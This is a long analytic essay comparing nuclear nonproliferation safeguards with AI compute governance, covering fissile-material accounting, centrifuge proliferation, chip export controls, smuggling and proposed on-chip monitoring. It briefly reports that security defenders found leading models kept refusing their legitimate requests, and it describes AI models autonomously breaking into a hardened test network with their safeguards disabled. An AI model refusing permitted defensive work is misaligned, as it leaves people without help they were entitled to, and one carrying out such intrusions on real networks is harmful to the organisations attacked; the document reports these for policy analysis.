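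Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of two general-purpose models. Each started with a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division. The models were given only the goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which resembles good engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run.

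The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

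The leap from no successes to a perfect score also owes something to the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with tasks graded by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains, but they look like rapid progress along a scale and not like the acquisition of a first bomb.

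Actual attacks have so far been less inventive than the tests. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness and did nothing an ordinary criminal could not have done, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. In late November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though the department continued to pay benefits and pensions. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. Such harm is serious, but far smaller than that of a nuclear explosion.

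The same ability to find security flaws also helps defenders. When AISI engineers used models to examine the institute's own research platform, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and finding it cost less than £150. A developer that removed this ability from its models would also remove it for the people who repair systems.

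Companies have therefore begun to restrict access according to the customer rather than the ability. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering vetted security teams a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after many defenders had found that leading models kept refusing their requests. The European rule on ammonium nitrate similarly lets farmers buy a product that the general public cannot. Vetting customers also partly answers Patel, because a developer that can see who is asking, and for what, may be able to stop an attack before it happens.

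The answer works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because an open-weight model has no seller to question the customer or refuse the next request. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, quoted in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, said that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than in most of 2025. Haigh, quoted in Help Net Security, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Hacking will still be a crime then, but police may have to catch people in other countries who run the model on their own machines.

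To prevent harm from abilities of this kind, a government has to act before the weights become public, whether by requiring approval before release or by imposing export controls like those the US placed on two Anthropic models in June. This argument for early control is much narrower than Thompson's. It covers models with a specific dangerous ability that their developers cannot separate from useful abilities, and leaves most of AI to the laws that already govern banking, medicine or transport.

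### Where the line came from

Someone would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, much as diplomats had to negotiate where peaceful nuclear use ended. In 1974 India set off a nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion. The claim had some plausibility, since the NPT contains an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Other governments mostly regarded it as a bomb test. Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, a limit set by negotiation as well as physics.

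Politics shaped the category of peaceful nuclear technology from the beginning. Röhrlich describes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" as partly an effort to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses.

AI companies have set the first thresholds themselves. OpenAI's safety rules give a model a "Critical" cyber rating if, among other possible grounds, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. Negotiators could argue for a long time about "many" and "hardened". When they argued about Iran's enrichment limit, they were discussing a percentage that any competent laboratory could measure and that would mean the same thing ten years later. Tests of AI ability go out of date much faster. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test and predicted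 that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt.

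## Fissile material as a chokepoint

Diplomats never fully agreed on where peaceful nuclear use ends. But a government that wanted a bomb needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whatever its stated intentions, and other governments could watch for both.

An input makes a good chokepoint if the dangerous activity requires it, it is hard to get, and outsiders can detect and count it, which is easier when only a few parties produce it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar list to argue for controls on AI chips. It adds that an input should be "excludable", meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it, as is possible with a kilogram of plutonium but not with a published formula.

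Fissile material does well on some of these points and only moderately on others. Weapon builders cannot do without it, and it is scarce even though many countries have uranium ore. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making the material as the most difficult step in building a weapon. Counting it is simple in principle, because a gram of plutonium is the same in every country and decade.

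Detection is less certain. Used reactor fuel is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding, but enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and a modest layer of lead can hide it from a border detector. The number of suppliers also weakens control. Since the 1970s the main exporting states have kept lists of nuclear equipment that they sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards. One of their associations, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, also lists dual-use goods, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues. A buyer whom one company turns away can therefore often try another.

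### How inspectors keep count

States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, including any they fail to declare. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists them as the three countries where the agency checks only specified items. Safeguards do not cover the material in these countries' weapons or the military stocks of the five recognised nuclear powers.

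Safeguards begin when a government declares a new plant to the IAEA, which it does as soon as it decides to build one. The declaration describes the plant's layout and the material that will move through it. Inspectors compare the finished building with this description and return later to look for changes. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel. A state has to describe its mines and ore mills only if it has accepted an additional protocol, a stricter agreement that the agency introduced in 1997.

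After that comes bookkeeping. The operator divides the plant into areas and records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. Usually once a year, the operator measures what is actually there and compares it with the books:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero at an ordinary power station, because the uranium sits in separate fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. It is rarely zero at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes or ends up in the waste.

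Inspectors check the operator's figures against their own measurements. They weigh containers, measure the radiation they emit and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Used fuel stored under water gives off a faint blue glow, which helps inspectors tell real assemblies from dummies. They measure a random selection of containers, large enough to give a chosen probability of detecting a diversion. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets that probability at 90 per cent for the stricter checks and 20 per cent for the less strict.

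Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. Some seals are simple devices with unique markings, which an inspector examines for tampering. Others monitor a fibre-optic loop around a container and record every time someone opens it. If a seal is broken, inspectors may have to measure the contents again, although the break doesn't prove that anything is missing.

All these methods track material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA then adopted environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, using instruments that can analyse trillionths of a gram. The share of uranium-235 in a particle shows how highly the uranium was enriched,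 but not who enriched it or where. When samples taken in Iran in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium, Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and later analysis supported this explanation for most of the particles.

### Amounts and deadlines

The IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon, and it has set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion:

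| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

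The goals come from the 2001 glossary, and the agency may relax them for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. They are already loose for separated material. A state that diverted plutonium metal might turn it into weapon parts in ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still be too late. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, though a state that planned to cheat would have good reason to do that first.

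### What a one per cent error can hide

Plants that process fissile material in bulk are the hardest to safeguard. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) illustrates the problem with a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year.

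Miller's result implies that about 7,480 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant annually. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms, or about 0.1 per cent of that. The standard measurement error at such plants is about 1 per cent:

Error = 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 75 kg

Because of this error, an honest operator will often find some plutonium apparently missing. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the error, or about 123 kilograms. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a real loss, they need the loss to exceed that level by the same margin again:

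Smallest loss reliably detected = 2 × 1.645 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. If only 8 kilograms were diverted, the same method would raise an alarm in about 6 years out of 100, compared with 5 when nothing is missing. The annual accounts would therefore be almost useless for detecting the theft of enough material for one bomb.

More frequent stocktaking reduces the error, because less plutonium passes through the plant between measurements. With weekly accounts, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would fall to about 5 kilograms. But Lyman notes that a full stocktake at a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would never run. Operators can estimate the material inside the equipment while it is running, though less accurately. Material is easier to account for at enrichment plants, where the expected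 error is 0.2 per cent in the IAEA's 2001 figures.

Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. A few months later officials put the unexplained part at 59 kilograms and attributed most of the rest to waste. At Thorp, a British plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for about eight months before the accounts showed a discrepancy. The leaked plutonium was still inside the building. Neither case involved a known theft, but both show that a large amount of plutonium can be unaccounted for over months or years.

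Lyman, then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, concludes that no plant of this kind should be trusted unless inspectors can detect every significant diversion in time. But his calculation leaves out the other safeguards, and a thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and guards. His more worrying point is that safeguards depend on co-operation. The designers of the Rokkasho system said the openness of the operator and the Japanese government was the most important reason the safeguards worked, and a government that wanted a bomb would not be so open.

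Accounting errors may matter more with terrorists than with governments. A government can make its own material in a secret plant, but a small group would almost certainly have to steal material or buy stolen material, and it would need only enough for one or two weapons. Sastry and colleagues note that nobody has ever carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, and they credit this partly to controls on the material.

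### How far the knowledge goes

Fissile material would matter less if designing a weapon were the main obstacle. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience and no secret information could design a bomb that would give a small country some influence abroad. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of countries would follow France, the fourth nuclear power.

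The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtained some of the records, the physicists could use open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They had to submit all questions to the supervising committee in writing, so that they could not tell from the members' facial expressions whether they were on the right track.

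The physicists' work took three years, and in April 1967 their finished design went through a hypothetical test. They judged it credible without a real explosion. After their final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who oversaw the project, told them the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* emphasises that Livermore picked the men for their ignorance of the subject. But Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had a large advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. However, two reviewers pointed out that the men had chosen the more interesting of two approaches, and that a real government might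 have preferred a quicker one.

The experiment also included a cost estimate for the whole project in a small country, and the largest expense was the plutonium. A reactor and its accompanying plants would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time and employ several hundred people, while two or three physicists had been enough for the design.

Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment could not show whether a small country's engineers could have made it from the drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of the difficulty lies in that step. They conclude from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit as well as explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, but people learn tacit knowledge, such as a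 machinist's feel for a metal or a designer's sense of which calculation to trust, mostly by working together. If states stopped designing weapons and the last designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A later generation could still make them, but would have to rediscover much of the craft.

Frank had taken a similar view in the 1960s. He told officials that stolen blueprints might reveal some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people thought real understanding was much harder to pass on.

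The early nuclear programmes partly support MacKenzie and Spinardi. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and still needed four years to explode a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the Manhattan Project, yet it did not test a bomb of its own until 1952, more than five years after deciding to build one. But both countries spent much of that time making plutonium, so it is unclear from the delays alone how much was due to a lack of skill and how much to a lack of material.

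The Nth Country Experiment can be reconciled with the argument about tacit knowledge. Livermore deliberately cut its physicists off from people with the relevant skills, and they still produced a credible design. The tacit knowledge they lacked would have mattered more in building the weapon, and most of all in the plants that make fissile material, where a state has to keep complicated machinery running for months or years. Lost or missing skill therefore strengthens the chokepoint, because it makes the material harder to produce.

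### Kemp's challenge

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, believes the chokepoint has largely gone. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could now make a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block.

Kemp's argument starts with the size of enrichment plants. The early ones were enormous. In a passage that Milan (2025) reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp says that enrichment once took nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp estimated that in 2014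 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

If Kemp is right, fissile material is a weaker chokepoint because the machines are no longer scarce, suppliers cannot withhold what a state makes for itself, and a plant that uses so little power is very hard to find. He therefore wants governments to pay less attention to technology and more to the fears and ambitions that lead states to want a bomb.

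He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that existing policies would not have stopped the programmes he examined. More than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges independently. American officials had expected something similar much earlier. Studies for the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that a secret plant would "not be too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive published these studies in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

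The main evidence against Kemp is the record of countries that wanted a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* names Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the main countries of concern over two decades and finds that none could make centrifuges unaided. All four looked for parts or know-how abroad. Kemp's own article with Wood and Glaser traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs from his Dutch employer in the 1970s and later sold centrifuge technology to other governments. Alex Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes Kemp's earlier count of at least twenty countries that had "built or acquired" the technology, a phrase that covers both countries whose own engineers built centrifuges, such as Sweden, and those that bought the technology from Khan.

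Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with a design that an American professor had published decades before. Within about a year its engineers were having trouble making the parts and running the test machines, and they turned to a foreign firm, according to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. The published design was not enough, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted. This does not refute Kemp's argument, because the Iraqis had started with an older and less efficient type of centrifuge than the one he has in mind. He also accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not manage a research programme.

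A country that bought centrifuges might still have been able to make them, since a government in a hurry may prefer to buy. But Italy and Sweden had advanced industries, so their success is weak evidence of what Libya could do. The evidence fits a narrower claim than Kemp's, that a country with competent engineers and a well-run programme can probably make its own centrifuges, while a weaker one still needs suppliers.

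Those weaker countries are among those that most worry other governments, so supply controls keep some of their value. Buying abroad also leaves traces. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to an Italian port, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, although it had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States.

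Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts that Kemp's article will settle the argument over whether to control supply or reduce demand, which has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. The answer depends partly on how often outsiders find secret plants in time, and the record is mixed. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, years before it was in regular use. But in November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall containing what they said were 2,000 working centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that foreign intelligence services had watched by satellite for decades.

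## Computer chips as a chokepoint

Most proposals to control AI through its hardware draw on Sastry and colleagues, who compared training a model with enriching uranium. Making chips corresponds to mining and milling uranium, and training corresponds to enrichment because it produces a model that may or may not be dangerously capable. Both processes are long and expensive, and each has a simple measure of quality. Uranium is measured by its share of uranium-235, and chips by the operations they perform per watt.

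The comparison between chips and uranium is inexact. Chips do the processing in a data centre, as centrifuges do in an enrichment plant, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the material, which ends up in the weapon. No part of a chip ends up in a model, and the chip's owner can use it to train another model as soon as the first is finished. Controls on chips therefore have more in common with export controls on centrifuge parts, which A. Q. Khan's network evaded for years, than with safeguards on plutonium.

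Chips are also harder for outsiders to monitor than enriched uranium. They reveal little about their owner's purpose, since the same fast chips can run a chatbot or a weather forecast. They emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up, and they leave no particles for inspectors to find after someone has moved them.

Chips do well on the other criteria for a chokepoint. Leading developers need tens of thousands of them to train a model. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Chips are also easy to count, because each is a separate object with a serial number and a known speed. An inspector would face none of the measurement error that can hide missing plutonium at a reprocessing plant.

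### Who makes the chips

Analysts compare chips' computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. By this measure, Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google supplied about a fifth, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei supplied the rest. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

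The supply chain is narrower at the manufacturing stage. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Only ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. No item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has so few manufacturers.

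A few companies also own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

But companies trade chips in quantities that have no parallel in fissile material. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026. The computing power the industry sells each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

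### What a large training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is ten times the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 per cent of their top speed. A day has 86,400 seconds:

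Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (100 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 29,000

Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so fewer than 13,000 of those would do.

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 29,000 chips would need about 37 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives a rule of thumb that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which puts the total at about 41 megawatts. That is the average combined electricity use of more than 30,000 American homes.

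Satellites can photograph the large grid connection and extensive cooling equipment that a site like this needs, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Kemp's small centrifuge plant would be much harder to find. Outsiders can even estimate what a data centre contains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of how much power the site's cooling equipment can handle, company statements and data on Huawei's chips.

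An observer can't tell from any of this what the chips are doing. As Sastry and colleagues point out, most data centres also run ordinary software, so the owner would have to report which work was AI. Some data centres are underground, though in 2024 nobody had yet shown that an AI supercomputer could be housed that way. A 40-megawatt site is also not unusual, since the world had an estimated 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in 2023.

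Counting chips as they leave the factory would avoid some of these problems. But 29,000 H100s provide only about 0.13 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship in 2026. A significant quantity of plutonium was a similarly small share of a year's throughput at Rokkasho. With chips, the difficulty comes from buyers reselling, moving and renting them out.

### What the American export rules closed

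In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines to China. The limits on chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers two new chips, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same computing speed for AI.

A year later the government closed this gap by replacing the limit on connections with one on performance density, the computing power per unit area of silicon. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules also effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third parties. Nvidia responded with another compliant chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in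 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The US government had meanwhile begun to target China's own chip production. In December 2024, new rules restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the list that American suppliers may not serve without a licence (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The rules were slow to affect Huawei because it had stockpiled large amounts of foreign memory and partly finished chips.

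The Biden administration issued the most far-reaching of the chip export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners and for small orders. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

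President Trump then loosened the controls on China. He allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, and in December he agreed to sales of the faster H200. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

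This time Beijing held up the trade. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips by May 2026, but Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived, partly because Beijing feared that imports would weaken China's own chip industry. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping such chips to China but did not publicly explain why.

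### Smuggled chips

Under the export rules, American officials had no reliable way to track a chip after its sale. Selling a controlled chip is legal in China, so smugglers only have to divert it from legal trade outside the country. Researchers at the American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the trade. For the first, its researchers added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to about 530,000 on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two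 gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power, enough for more than 20 clusters like the one in the example.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling remains hidden. Some of the largest cases are also still allegations. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's count of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites came to about 86,000. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and investigations continue, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026).

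National trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Comparing the two countries' records in this way resembles the bookkeeping in nuclear safeguards.

On-site checks of chips are easier to fool than nuclear inspections. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China, and stuck them on other machines. A nuclear inspector can measure what is in a container instead of relying on its label. Someone inspecting servers could open them and test the chips, but would need the owner's permission,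 and China has never agreed to anything like nuclear safeguards for its chips.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, which let them use advanced chips without importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. At the speeds in the example, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Data centres that share work over a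 network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run among several small providers.

A seller must also find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre refuses to give enough information, the government presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

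The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, though exporters must report shipments to them. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

As worded, the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not left the country. It is also unclear how much of the earlier renting was legal. The Commerce Department now says its 2023 rules already prohibited it, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable.

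### Building the monitor into the chip

If chips could keep a trustworthy record of their own work, inspectors would have less need of sales records and visits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed ways of monitoring or limiting the use of AI hardware and rated how close each is to working. Five of the monitoring methods compare as follows:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
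|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | They miss privately owned data centres |
| Electricity use | Usable now to find large sites | It cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the data centre co-operates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work among providers |
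| Counters on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype exists |

The recognition software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model when no one was trying to disguise the training. A government that wanted to hide its training would try to make it look like other work.

Cheating would be harder with on-chip counters. H100s already count their operations, but engineers added the counters to find faults, and an owner can get at them through the chip's built-in software. One design spreads up to 10,000 tiny locks across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. Each lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of the transistors on an H100. Another design uses a separate guard processor, in a sealed enclosure, to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. A single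 guard would be easier to protect, but an attacker who defeated it would control the whole chip.

Ansari cites estimates that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get them into wide use. The review found the other tools that a treaty between rivals would need most to be similarly immature. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in the meantime, leaving fewer producers willing to install the counters. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, much like IAEA seals, as the standard, because a determined state could probably break into any chip it owned.

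Older chips would be a problem for a while. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then within four years of the changeover, chips without counters would make up less than 3 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. Even that small share could be dangerous, because the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would fill almost 700 clusters of 29,000, although some will have worn out by then.

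### A narrow supply chain or a mass-market product

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. These figures do not isolate the effect of the export rules, because nobody can observe what China would have bought otherwise. But Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced chips before the rules tightened, so it would probably have sold far more there without them.

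The effect on models seems smaller. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using better methods and learning from existing models.

Supporters of the controls stress that the foreign suppliers are hard to replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, but with less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as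 TSMC.

On this view, selling chips to China gives away an advantage that China cannot soon obtain by itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong alone would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

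Critics answer that a control on a commercial product sold by the million will be evaded, and that it leaves Chinese chipmakers without foreign competition at home. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia did lose sales. In May, Reuters reported his warning that the company's share in China had effectively fallen to zero. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips.

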